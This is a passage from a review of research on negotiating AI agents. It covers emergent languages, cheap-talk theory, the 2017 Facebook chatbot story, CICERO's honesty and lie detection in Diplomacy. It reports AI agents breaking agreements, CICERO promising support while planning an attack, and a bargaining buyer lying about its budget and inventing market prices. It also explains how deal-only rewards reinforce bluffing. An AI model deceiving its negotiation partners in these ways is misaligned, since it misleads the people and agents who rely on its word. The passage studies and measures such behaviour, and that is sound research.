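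Suppose an agreement is worth 0.5 to France, which thinks there is a 0.8 chance that Italy will keep it. France's score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the agreement is worth only 0.2 to Italy, which thinks there is a 0.9 chance that France will keep it, Italy's score is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the overall score is 0.40 × 0.18 = 0.072. If it were worth 0.5 to Italy as well, the overall score would be 0.18. An agreement scores well only if both players gain from it and trust each other to keep it.

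In records of online games, Kulkarni and colleagues detected agreements more accurately than earlier methods did, and their scores distinguished kept agreements from broken ones. The method needs access to all private conversations, which a company might have for its own agents but a player would not. It also records every coalition as a set of agreements between pairs. If three players make a plan that works only if all of them take part, the method records up to three separate agreements and may not capture that one refusal would undo them all.

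## Do negotiating agents develop a language of their own?

The coalition detector that Kulkarni and colleagues built for Diplomacy works because the players write in English. Researchers can instead give agents symbols with no initial meaning and reward the agents only for the negotiation's outcome. If the symbols acquire meanings during training, they form an emergent language.

### Speaking and listening

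Two agents can exchange long strings of symbols without communicating. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes two kinds of evidence for communication. Positive signalling means that a message depends on what the sender knows, sees or does. Positive listening means that the message changes what the receiver does. For example, an agent that sends the symbol 6 whenever it values the hats highly shows positive signalling, but if its partner makes the same offer after every symbol, the partner does not show positive listening.

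A simpler test is to close the message channel and see whether scores fall. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that this proves little, because the channel gives a network extra capacity, which may help it learn even if the messages carry no information.

An observer can also misunderstand what a code means. In one game that Bouchacourt and Baroni describe, a sender sees two photographs and sends a symbol to tell a receiver which one to pick. The photographs show about 500 kinds of object, but when Bouchacourt and Baroni tested successful agents on images of random noise, the agents did nearly as well. Their symbols probably compared shallow properties of the two images, such as brightness, rather than naming objects such as dogs and cars.

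### How much can a biased sender convey?

In the photograph game, both agents want the receiver to pick correctly, but a negotiator often gains by misleading its partner, which limits what its messages can mean. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, derived this limit for the earlier example, where a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does.

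In the simplest version, every value of the number θ is equally likely. If the receiver picks action y, it loses (y − θ)² and the sender loses (y − θ − b)², where b is the sender's bias. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would always add b to the truth, and the receiver would stop believing them. The sender can therefore credibly report only which of a set of ranges contains θ, and the receiver picks the midpoint of that range.

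For this to be an equilibrium, a sender whose number lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must not care which one it reports. Its preferred action, b above the boundary, must therefore be equally far from the two midpoints. This makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges fill the line when

$$Nw + 2bN(N-1) = 1$$

Since w must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, there can be at most three ranges, running from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The messages are vaguest at the top, the direction in which the sender would like to exaggerate. With a bias of 0.1, there can be at most two ranges. With a bias of 0.25 or more, there can be only one, so the message conveys nothing.

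The general theorem requires the sender's preferred action to exceed the receiver's by at least some fixed amount for every value of the number the sender knows. Kono and Kandori, in a 2021 corrigendum, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem. The theorem covers only a single number, and parties that negotiate over several items may be able to communicate more. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller knows how much the buyer would like each good and only wants to make a sale, so it would exaggerate the quality of both but has no reason to lie about which is better. Saying which is better raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both parties gain. By the same reasoning, a party dividing books and hats might credibly say which it prefers,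 even if it could not credibly say how much it needs them.

Learning agents won't necessarily communicate when they can, because ignoring messages is always an equilibrium too. Garrido-Merchán points out that training hasn't necessarily failed when agents end up ignoring their channel, since they have reached an equilibrium, though not the most useful one.

### Negotiating with meaningless symbols

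Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested whether agents would learn to use such a channel. Their game resembles the books-and-hats game of 2017, but the agents saw no human dialogue. They negotiated over up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent had a private value between 0 and 10 for each type. The agents took turns, with agent A always going first. Each turn, an agent could make a proposal or accept its partner's last one, which ended the negotiation. Both got nothing if they ran out of turns.

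With a limit of exactly ten turns, agent B has the last turn and can only accept or get nothing, so agent A could wait until the ninth turn and demand almost everything. To remove this advantage, Cao and colleagues drew the number of turns at random, between 4 and 10, from a distribution with a mean of about 7. A rough estimate of the effect assumes that the agents divide a single pie, see each other's offers and reason backwards from the possible deadlines. Under these assumptions, agent A gets the whole pie with ten fixed turns and about 54% with the random deadline.

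The agents had two possible channels. One showed each agent its partner's proposals, which were binding if accepted. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not binding ("cheap talk"). When only the symbol channel was open, proposals still determined the split, but each agent had to decide whether to accept its partner's proposal without seeing it.

Cao and colleagues trained self-interested and prosocial pairs of agents with REINFORCE, as Lewis and colleagues had, over 500,000 batches of 128 games. They repeated the training 20 times with different random starting points. The table shows the two agents' combined reward as a fraction of the best possible.

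| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Self-interested agents did no better with symbols than with no channel. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, whatever the items were, and which agent claimed everything varied at random. Their score is about what this behaviour would produce. An item is worth 5 on average to one agent, and the higher of the two agents' values averages 6.8, so giving everything to one agent achieves roughly 73% of the best total.

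Self-interested agents negotiated when they could see each other's proposals. Each received more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it, and they lowered their early demands as the negotiation went on. The middle half of their scores lay between 0.81 and 0.95, with or without symbols.

### What the prosocial agents said

To test whether the prosocial agents' symbols meant anything, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from the messages and the item pool. It guessed agent B's values correctly 81% of the time and agent A's 26% of the time, where chance was 20%. For self-interested pairs, it got 25% and 21%. In prosocial pairs, B had learned to describe its values to A, which had learned to convey almost nothing itself and to work out the best split from B's messages.

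There is also evidence that A responded to B's messages. The network guessed 80% of the accepted proposal correctly from the messages and the pool together, compared with 57% from the pool alone. In one published negotiation over four peppers, five cherries and a strawberry, A first claimed the cherries and the strawberry. After a message from B, it claimed only the cherries. The strawberry was worth 9 to A and 10 to B, so this change raised their total, but only from 72 to 73. Replacing B's messages with others and checking whether A's proposals changed would be a more direct test.

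The overall gain was also small. Symbols raised the prosocial score from 0.95 to 0.99, which removed four fifths of the small remaining loss and made the results much more consistent. The prosocial agents had every reason to be honest, but they needed to communicate very little, because an agent that keeps every item type it values above 5 and leaves the rest would achieve about 93% of the best total without knowing anything about its partner.

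### Is cooperation necessary?

Cao and colleagues take the contrast between the two kinds of agent as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge, but the design of the game suggests a narrower conclusion. When proposals are hidden, a partner's decision to accept can't depend on what the proposal contains. So whatever messages the agents have exchanged, a self-interested agent loses nothing by claiming every item it values, which leaves its partner at most the items it doesn't value. With symbols only, the self-interested agents were therefore in almost pure conflict over whose claim would take effect, and theory predicts no meaningful communication in that case. The experiment compared fully shared interests with almost fully opposed ones, and most real negotiations fall between the two.

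When both channels were open, which is closer to ordinary bargaining, the symbols made no apparent difference either. But the agents could already see each other's proposals, which were informative and binding, so the non-binding symbols had little to add.

Cao and colleagues also cite Crawford and Sobel for the prediction that no communication should be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount. Crawford and Sobel's theorem does rule out exact messages for any such divergence, but it rules out all communication only when the divergence is large. Cao and colleagues' more promising suggestion is that their result may be due to their agents having no memory of earlier games. An agent that met the same partner repeatedly could punish it for saying one thing and claiming another, so messages might become more trustworthy.

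*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) finds that agents trained with standard methods do learn to communicate when their interests partly conflict. In its modified sender-receiver game, where the researchers could vary the degree of conflict, agents communicated more when their interests overlapped more, as one would expect from Crawford and Sobel's theorem. The paper also returns to the negotiation game in which earlier agents had failed to learn to communicate, and reports that competing agents did communicate after a slight modification to the game.

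Agents therefore need some shared interest to communicate, but not full cooperation, and they can communicate more when their interests overlap more. A later survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), likewise rules out meaningful communication only in fully competitive or manipulative settings.

### A different code for each partner

A code that works between two agents may be useless with other agents. In a game with two messages and two states, either message can stand for either state, and both assignments work equally well. Garrido-Merchán notes that separate training runs therefore generally produce incompatible codes.

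Cao and colleagues saw something similar when they trained one agent with a community of ten prosocial and self-interested agents. In one version, the agent was prosocial, as were five of its partners, and no agent carried a name tag. The prosocial agents learned to use symbols and reached 0.98 of the best joint reward, compared with 0.95 without a communication channel. But the partners, though they had all learned to talk to the same agent, differed in which pairs of adjacent symbols they used most. The correlation between any two partners' rankings of these pairs was between −0.23 and 0.27, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

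When agents carried name tags, agent A could tell who was prosocial without using the messages, and no language developed. Cao and colleagues suspect that the tags made it easy for training to settle on a strategy that ignored the messages. In other games, contact among several agents can help a shared language develop. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a study in which two agents developed different codes, but adding a third agent was enough to produce a shared one.

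### The 2017 shutdown story

The best-known example of agents inventing a language comes from the experiment by Lewis and colleagues at Facebook. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) reported that Facebook had abandoned the experiment because two programs were using a language that only they understood, and quoted a line from one of them, "you i i i everything else". BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* traces how the story spread through several news outlets between 30 July and 1 August 2017.

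The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* dismissed the alarm about the chatbots on 1 August 2017. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson said the researchers had stopped the programs from creating their own language because this "wasn't what they set out to investigate" and was affecting the study. The programs were experimental and had never been part of a product.

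Lewis and colleagues kept one agent fixed to stop the pair from drifting away from human language, and continued the experiment. They do not analyse the altered messages. To tell whether a phrase such as "i i i" belonged to a code or was just bad English, one would need to know whether it depended on the speaker's private values and changed the partner's decisions.

The agents' language could drift from ordinary usage because the reward depended on the items an agent received, not on its grammar. An agent that learns with a fixed partner trained to imitate people has to remain intelligible to that partner. If both agents learn, each can adapt to the other's odd phrasing, and the reward gives them no incentive to return to ordinary language.

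Lewis and colleagues measured a small shift in language even though they kept one agent fixed and regularly trained the other on human dialogues. They used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the words people wrote. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Reinforcement learning raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.86 on dialogues kept out of training. Lewis and colleagues caution that the increase needn't mean worse language, because an agent that bargains differently from people will also say different things.

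Large language models start with a much firmer grasp of ordinary language, but training can still change how they write. One of Tabacof and Joglekar's small seller models became repetitive, though there is no sign that its stock phrases took on new meanings. The 2026 experiments on price and contract bargaining used a partner that didn't learn, so they can't show whether two language models would drift away from ordinary language if both learned together.

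### Agents that already share a language

Models that start with a common language can still fail to understand one another. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied this with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They did not train the models or test the most capable ones available.

Two agents share a limited supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each has its own budget and private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then the two decide separately what to buy. If together they buy more of any resource than is available, both get nothing for that round. Yao and colleagues call this overbuying an overdraw. Each game lasts four rounds.

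Yao and colleagues varied how much the agents' goals conflicted by changing a compatibility ratio, which is the best joint reward divided by the sum of what each agent could earn with the supply to itself. At a ratio of 1, both agents can have everything they want. At 0.5, the best joint reward only equals what one agent could earn alone. The table compares pairs of identical models with and without messages. Efficiency is the joint reward as a share of the best possible.

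| Compatibility | Efficiency, silent | Efficiency, with messages | Rounds without overdraw, silent | Rounds without overdraw, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talk helped most when goals conflicted most, which seems to contradict the result of Cao and colleagues. But even agents with conflicting goals share an interest in avoiding an overdraw, and most of the improvement came from this shared interest. At a ratio of 0.5, dividing efficiency by the share of rounds without an overdraw gives about 83% for silent pairs and 91% for pairs that talked, so silent pairs did nearly as well when they avoided an overdraw. Messages could help agents avoid overdraws from the first round because the words already had meanings.

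The agents still fell well short of what was possible. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it knew both agents' projects. But pairs of copies of the same model that could exchange messages found the best joint plan in only 33.0% of rounds at a ratio of 0.5, and in 70.2% when their goals were fully compatible.

Some pairs settled too early. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource, and nearly half of these rounds had a suboptimal result. The agents' projects need different things, which an equal split ignores even if it sounds fair. Pairs also repeated exactly the same purchases 29.2% of the time after rounds that avoided an overdraw but could have gone better. Where goals conflict, an obvious convention is to take turns getting the larger reward, but the agents kept this up over all four rounds in only 2.2% of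 cases.

Copies of the same model did not generally understand each other better than different models did. At a ratio of 0.5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet paired with GPT-5 mini reached an efficiency of 79.8%, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. If copies shared a private way of communicating, it did not help them much here.

The most serious failures came after the agents had apparently agreed. A language model that labelled the dialogues found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds that ended in an overdraw. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, so the figure is approximate. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, then worked out its purchases in its private notes without referring to the proposal. In other cases, an agent's partner accepted its plan, and the agent then bought whatever would earn it the most.

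To test whether more information would solve these problems, Yao and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects before they talked. Efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%. The share of rounds in which the agents misunderstood each other's situation, as labelled by the language model, fell from 37.5% to 1.0%. But the share of rounds with an abandoned agreement fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%, and the agents became twice as likely to repeat a mediocre plan.

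Yao and colleagues interpret abandoned agreements mainly as a failure to connect the meaning of earlier words to later actions. This interpretation fits an agent that forgets its own proposal better than one that wins its partner's consent and then switches to a more profitable plan, since the second agent may have understood the agreement. Yao and colleagues leave distinguishing failed understanding from deliberate defection to future work.

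## Do agents trained to negotiate learn to deceive?

Some of the models that Yao and colleagues tested got their partner to agree to a plan and then bought whatever would earn them the most. Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes deception as output that systematically misrepresents information when this brings some advantage. *AI Deception* (2025) bases its definition on signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception among animals. Under definitions like these, an agent deceives if its messages tend to give others false beliefs and it gains as a result, even if it has no wish to deceive.

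### Four ways to mislead a partner

| Kind | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A buyer invents a cheaper offer from another shop | The facts, and a sign that the agent had access to them |
| Bluff about preferences | A buyer with $56 says it can't pay more than $30 | The agent's private values or limits |
| Withheld information | A seller doesn't mention that a bicycle has a cracked frame | What the agent knew, and what its partner could reasonably expect to hear |
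| Broken promise | A player promises support and then attacks | The agent's plan when it made the promise, and what it did later |

Bluffs are the easiest to check, because the program that runs the game gave the agent its private values, which can be compared with what the agent claimed. Withholding information is harder to judge. A buyer that doesn't reveal its budget misleads nobody, since no seller expects to hear it, but a seller that doesn't mention a cracked frame lets the buyer go on believing something false. Breaking a promise doesn't prove that the agent made it insincerely, because the agent may have meant to keep it and then changed its mind.

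To show that negotiation training taught an agent any of these habits, researchers also need to know how common the habit was beforehand. People bluff, so a model that has learned from their writing may bluff before anyone rewards it for reaching a deal.

### Why a reward for the deal can favour all four

In most of the bargaining experiments, the reward depends only on how the negotiation ends. The trained buyer in the cologne example received a reward of about 0.79 for paying $30 out of a budget of $56, and it would have received the same reward if everything it said had been true.

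Suppose this buyer attempts the negotiation eight times. In four attempts it claims that $30 is its limit, and in the other four it offers $30 without that claim. Three of the bluffs lead to a deal, but only one of the plain offers does. Under GRPO, which compares attempts at the same scenario, each deal gets a credit of +1 and each failure −1. The bluffing attempts have a total credit of +2 and the plain ones −2, so the updated buyer will bluff more often, even though nobody intended to reward lying. GRPO also reinforces inventing a rival offer, staying silent about the budget or making an empty promise, if doing so makes a good deal more likely.

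Bluffing works only if the partner responds to what the agent says. If the seller looked only at the price, bluffs and plain offers would do equally well. A seller that learned from experience might come to distrust a claim it had heard hundreds of times. The 2026 bargaining studies used partners that did not learn, so a lie that worked early in training could keep working. *AI Deception* states that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when external conditions trigger it. That claim seems too strong for negotiation, where the incentive depends so much on the partner.

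An agent that plans during the conversation can come to mislead in a similar way. Lewis and colleagues point out that people were generally honest in the dialogues they collected, so a model that imitates them gives deceptive messages a low probability. But an agent that uses rollouts sends whichever candidate message leads to the best simulated result, even if it is deceptive.

### The agent that asked for worthless books

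Lewis and colleagues claimed that their 2017 agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. They reported numerous cases in which an agent showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later gave it up as if compromising, and they printed one of these dialogues.

The pool held four books, two hats and a ball. The agent, which used reinforcement learning and rollouts, valued each hat at 5 and everything else at nothing. Its human partner valued each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. The agent opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. The partner refused, saying the ball was worth nothing to them. The agent then said that it needed the hats and that the partner could have the rest. The partner accepted, and the agent scored 10 to the partner's 6.

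The agent opened by asking for four books it had no use for, which gave it something to concede later. If that apparent concession persuaded the partner to agree, the opening request worked as a feint. But the partner might have accepted the final offer even if the agent had opened with it, because it gave them 6 points and failing to agree would have given them none. Testing this would require running the same negotiations with an agent that asked only for the hats.

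The person made the only clearly false statement in the dialogue, since the ball was worth 2 points to them. The agent told the truth about needing the hats.

A simpler explanation for the opening is that the agent had learned to start with broad demands. In another printed dialogue, where it held out for a book and a hat, it opened in almost the same way, offering the balls in exchange for the hat and the book. That demand matched its real values exactly. An agent that habitually offers one type of item and asks for the rest would produce both openings, and would appear to feign interest whenever the rest included something worthless. Training gave the agent no reason to be more precise, because receiving worthless items carried no penalty and its practice partner gave in easily.

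Data on how often the agent asked for worthless items would help to decide between the two explanations. If it was using them as bargaining chips, it should ask for them more often than the imitation model does, and more often when its partner is likely to want them. Lewis and colleagues give neither comparison, nor the share of dialogues with feigned interest. They describe deceit as a skill that requires forming hypotheses about another agent's beliefs, but this dialogue can't establish that the agent did so. The rollouts simulated the partner's replies, so the agent may have chosen its opening because broad demands led to better simulated deals. That involves predicting what the partner will say, but not necessarily what the partner believes.

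The agents' habit of opening a counter-offer with "I agree" may be a better example of deception. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the phrase as a way to get an offer accepted, because in the human dialogues such messages usually came near the end and were rarely followed by further bargaining. If so, the agents were falsely signalling agreement for its expected effect. The deception wasn't very effective, since people could read the rest of the message.

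### CICERO's messages and plans

Players have much more reason to mislead each other in Diplomacy, where promises aren't binding. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) introduced Meta's CICERO, which combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. It infers the other players' beliefs and intentions from the board position and its conversations, then chooses orders for its own units.

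CICERO's language model writes each message to fit a plan. Its input includes the conversation so far, the orders CICERO plans to give this turn, and the orders from the message's recipient that would benefit CICERO. For example, if CICERO plans to move into Burgundy with Italy's support, the model will tend to write a message asking Italy for that support.

Basing messages on real intentions should make CICERO more honest and better at coordinating with its partners. But a player that talks about its real plans may warn a neighbour of an attack. CICERO therefore filters its messages before sending them, removing any that make no sense, contradict its plan or would weaken its position. This allows it to keep a hostile plan to itself without saying anything false.

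CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### Was CICERO honest?

Meta described CICERO as honest, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) challenge that claim in *AI Deception*. In one of their examples, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* repeats, CICERO promised to support England while secretly coordinating with Germany to attack it. Park and colleagues also found what they consider premeditated deception, betrayal and open lies in CICERO's messages from games it played as France.

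One possible defence is that plans change. CICERO may promise support and intend to give it, then learn something from another player and find a better move. In that case, CICERO would have broken its promise but not lied when it made it. This could explain many betrayals, but not the English case if CICERO had already arranged the attack with Germany when it promised England its support. Such cases could be settled by looking up CICERO's plan at the time it sent each message, which should be possible with a computer program, though not with a human player.

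Messages consistent with CICERO's planned orders can also deceive in other ways. Orders for the current turn can show whether a statement such as "I'm moving to Burgundy" is true, but they are little help in checking a promise to defend someone who might be attacked later, or an explanation of why CICERO made an earlier move.

The examples show that CICERO sometimes misled other players, but not how often it did so or whether it did so more than people. Its victories don't show that it was a skilled deceiver either. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* confirms that CICERO can win most games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. According to the paper, a real master of the game would need to keep messages consistent with actions and use communication to persuade and deceive, among other skills. The paper also judges that people are still better at resisting deception.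 If CICERO won mostly through good tactics, its misleading messages may have contributed little.

If a general language model lies while playing Diplomacy through the software of Duffy and colleagues, this shows that it can lie when prompted to play the game, but not that learning to negotiate made it more likely to lie.

### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues used part of CICERO to detect lies in Diplomacy (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025). In one example, Italy tells France that it will move its army from Tyrolia to Munich. France believes this and loses Burgundy, then Marseilles, to Germany. With a warning, France could have defended Burgundy.

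Their method starts by translating a message into a formal proposal, which records the orders that the sender asks for and the orders it promises in return. CICERO's value function then estimates how much future reward each player would get under different combinations of orders. Suppose player j makes a proposal to player i. Let âᵢ be what j asks i to do and âⱼ what j promises to do. Let aᵢ be what i would otherwise have done, and aⱼ what j might do instead of keeping the promise. The method calculates three values:

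$$\text{Bait} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat a_j)$$

$$\text{Switch} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j)$$

$$\text{Edge} = u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

Here uᵢ and uⱼ are the two players' estimated future rewards. Bait measures how attractive the proposal looks to i if j keeps its word. Switch is what i would lose if it followed the proposal and j broke its word. Edge is what j would gain from i following the proposal, given that j breaks its word. Wongkamjan and colleagues call the method counterfactual because it compares moves that the players may never make.

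Suppose France expects a reward of 0.24 if it follows its own plan and Italy keeps its word. If France accepts Italy's proposal instead, it expects 0.30 if Italy keeps its word and 0.15 if Italy doesn't. The bait is the 0.06 France gains by accepting if Italy keeps its word, and the switch is the 0.15 France loses if it accepts and Italy breaks its word. When Italy breaks its word, it expects 0.28 if France has accepted the proposal and 0.22 if France has followed its own plan. The edge is the 0.06 Italy gains by deceiving France into accepting.

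A small neural network combines these values with a numerical summary of the message's wording to classify the message as a lie or not. It was trained on messages from 12 games between people, in which the players marked which of their own messages contained lies. They marked 842 of 17,289 messages, or about 5%. When Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the lies by keyword, 286 concerned moves on the board, the kind of lie their method can analyse. Far fewer involved feigned trust (28), false excuses (27) or withheld information (24).

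They trained the network on about 1,800 messages and tested it on another 1,000, 80 of which were lies. In the table, precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual method | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Counterfactual method with human-written proposals | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Earlier neural network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
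| Llama 3.1 judging the message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 comparing promises with predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |

The counterfactual method flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly, and missed 61 lies, about three quarters of the total. Wongkamjan and colleagues had aimed for high recall, but their method had high precision and low recall. Because it flagged so few messages, its precision is uncertain and could plausibly be as low as 0.75.

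When Llama 3.1 judged messages directly, it flagged 45.5% of them as lies. Of the flagged messages, 9.5% were lies (a precision of 0.095), which is hardly better than guessing, since 8% of all messages were lies. But Wongkamjan and colleagues used a version with only 8 billion parameters, and a leading model of 2026 might do much better.

The counterfactual method missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that it could translate. The method can't analyse a false excuse or a false declaration of friendship that involves no orders. Its one false alarm was an honest offer from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its word. The three values measure how tempting deception would be, so the method can wrongly flag a player that is tempted but stays honest.

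Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried the counterfactual method on a much larger set of games from Meta, with 13 million messages from people and CICERO. No one had marked the lies in these games, so human reviewers checked the flagged messages by comparing senders' promises with their later orders. The method flagged 1.4% of the messages it examined, and the reviewers judged 72.7% of these to be deceptive. When Llama compared promises with predicted orders, it flagged 6.6%, of which 28.2% were deceptive. The share of all lies that the counterfactual method found is unknown, but if 5% of messages were lies, as in the smaller set of games, it found only about a fifth of them.

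The reviewers could see that a player had broken a promise but not whether the player had intended to keep it. The larger test therefore can't settle the dispute over CICERO's honesty, especially since its precision figure combines human and CICERO messages. The smaller set of games is better evidence of intent, because the senders themselves said which messages were lies.

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest using such warnings to make people question a suspicious proposal, but they have not tested this in live games. A player who relied on the warnings would still need to be suspicious of messages the method didn't flag.

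### Did bargaining training make language models lie more?

Hua and colleagues (2026) and Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how their models' messages changed with training, but they don't count lies before and after. The closest figures come from Hua and colleagues, who trained a buyer on Craigslist prices, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

The share of the buyer's messages that mentioned its private target price fell from 52.7% before training to 1.0% after the imitation stage. Over the same stage, the share that referred to market prices or comparable goods rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The game provides no information about comparable prices, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer made up some of these references, which they treat as a flaw rather than a bargaining skill.

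Inventing a market price is making a false statement, unlike keeping the target price private, which is ordinary discretion. The rate of invented prices must be below 29.6%, though it is unclear by how much. The increase came with imitation, before the buyer was rewarded for its deals, so the examples it imitated may have taught it to make up prices. Reinforcement learning could still have encouraged the habit afterwards.

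Reinforcement learning clearly made the models' language firmer. Phrases such as "final offer" appeared in 3% of the Craigslist buyer's messages after imitation and 23% after reinforcement learning. In the camping task, where the model trained without an imitation stage, the share rose from 1% to 11%. One trained model said it required at least two food packages. Taken literally, this was probably a bluff, since a deal with one food package and plenty of other supplies could still have been better than no deal.

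Counting such phrases doesn't show how many were false. That would require comparing each stated limit with the agent's private one, or checking whether the agent later accepted worse terms. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always make these phrases more common. In the task of dividing books, hats and balls, firm language appeared in 2% of the model's messages both before and after training.

In the cologne negotiation reported by Liu and colleagues, the trained buyer lied about how much it could pay. Each model writes private notes that its partner can't see. When the seller asked for $35, the buyer wrote in its notes that this was still within its $56 budget. In the same turn, it offered $30 and told the seller that it could go no higher.

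It is less clear that training taught the buyer to do this. In the same negotiation, the seller, an untrained copy of the same model, claimed that it couldn't go below $30, although its cost was $23.24. The model could already bluff without the training, at least as a seller. The buyer's instructions also included a sample reply in which a buyer says money is tight and asks to buy an apple for $10. The trained buyer opened the cologne negotiation by saying money was tight and asking to pay $10, so it may simply have adapted the sample.

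The untrained buyer, by contrast, had truthfully told the seller its maximum. Training may well have taught the buyer to bluff instead of being honest, but we can't tell how often this happened from one negotiation before training and one after. Self-interested agents also don't always lie. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the models that Piche and colleagues trained told the truth about their hands and still claimed every coin.

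### Would honesty cost the agent anything?

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hua and colleagues penalised false statements, so their results don't show how much reward an agent would lose by being honest. An experiment could measure this by training two buyers in the same way, except that one loses points whenever it states a limit that contradicts its budget. The program running the game has access to the budget and could check explicit claims about it automatically. Invented market prices would be harder to catch, because the program would have to identify each claim and determine whether it was true.

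Such a rule wouldn't require the buyer to reveal its budget. The untrained cologne buyer could have kept quiet about its maximum without lying, and the trained one could have made the same offers without calling $30 its limit. The seller wrote in its private notes that $30 left a reasonable profit and that the buyer had capped its offer there. The bluff may have helped, but the offer might have succeeded without it.

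In some situations, being unable to lie would benefit an agent. In the earlier example from Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender with a bias of b = 0.05 could credibly distinguish only three ranges of the number it knew, with widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. The sender's expected loss is

$$b^2 + \frac{0.133^3 + 0.333^3 + 0.533^3}{12} \approx 0.018$$

If the sender could report only the exact number, and the receiver knew this, the receiver would choose that number. The sender's loss would then be b², or 0.0025. The sender loses much more from the receiver's distrust than it could gain by exaggerating.

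This benefit depends on the receiver knowing that the sender can't lie. If a buyer follows an honesty rule without its partner knowing, it gives up whatever it would have gained by bluffing and gets no extra trust.
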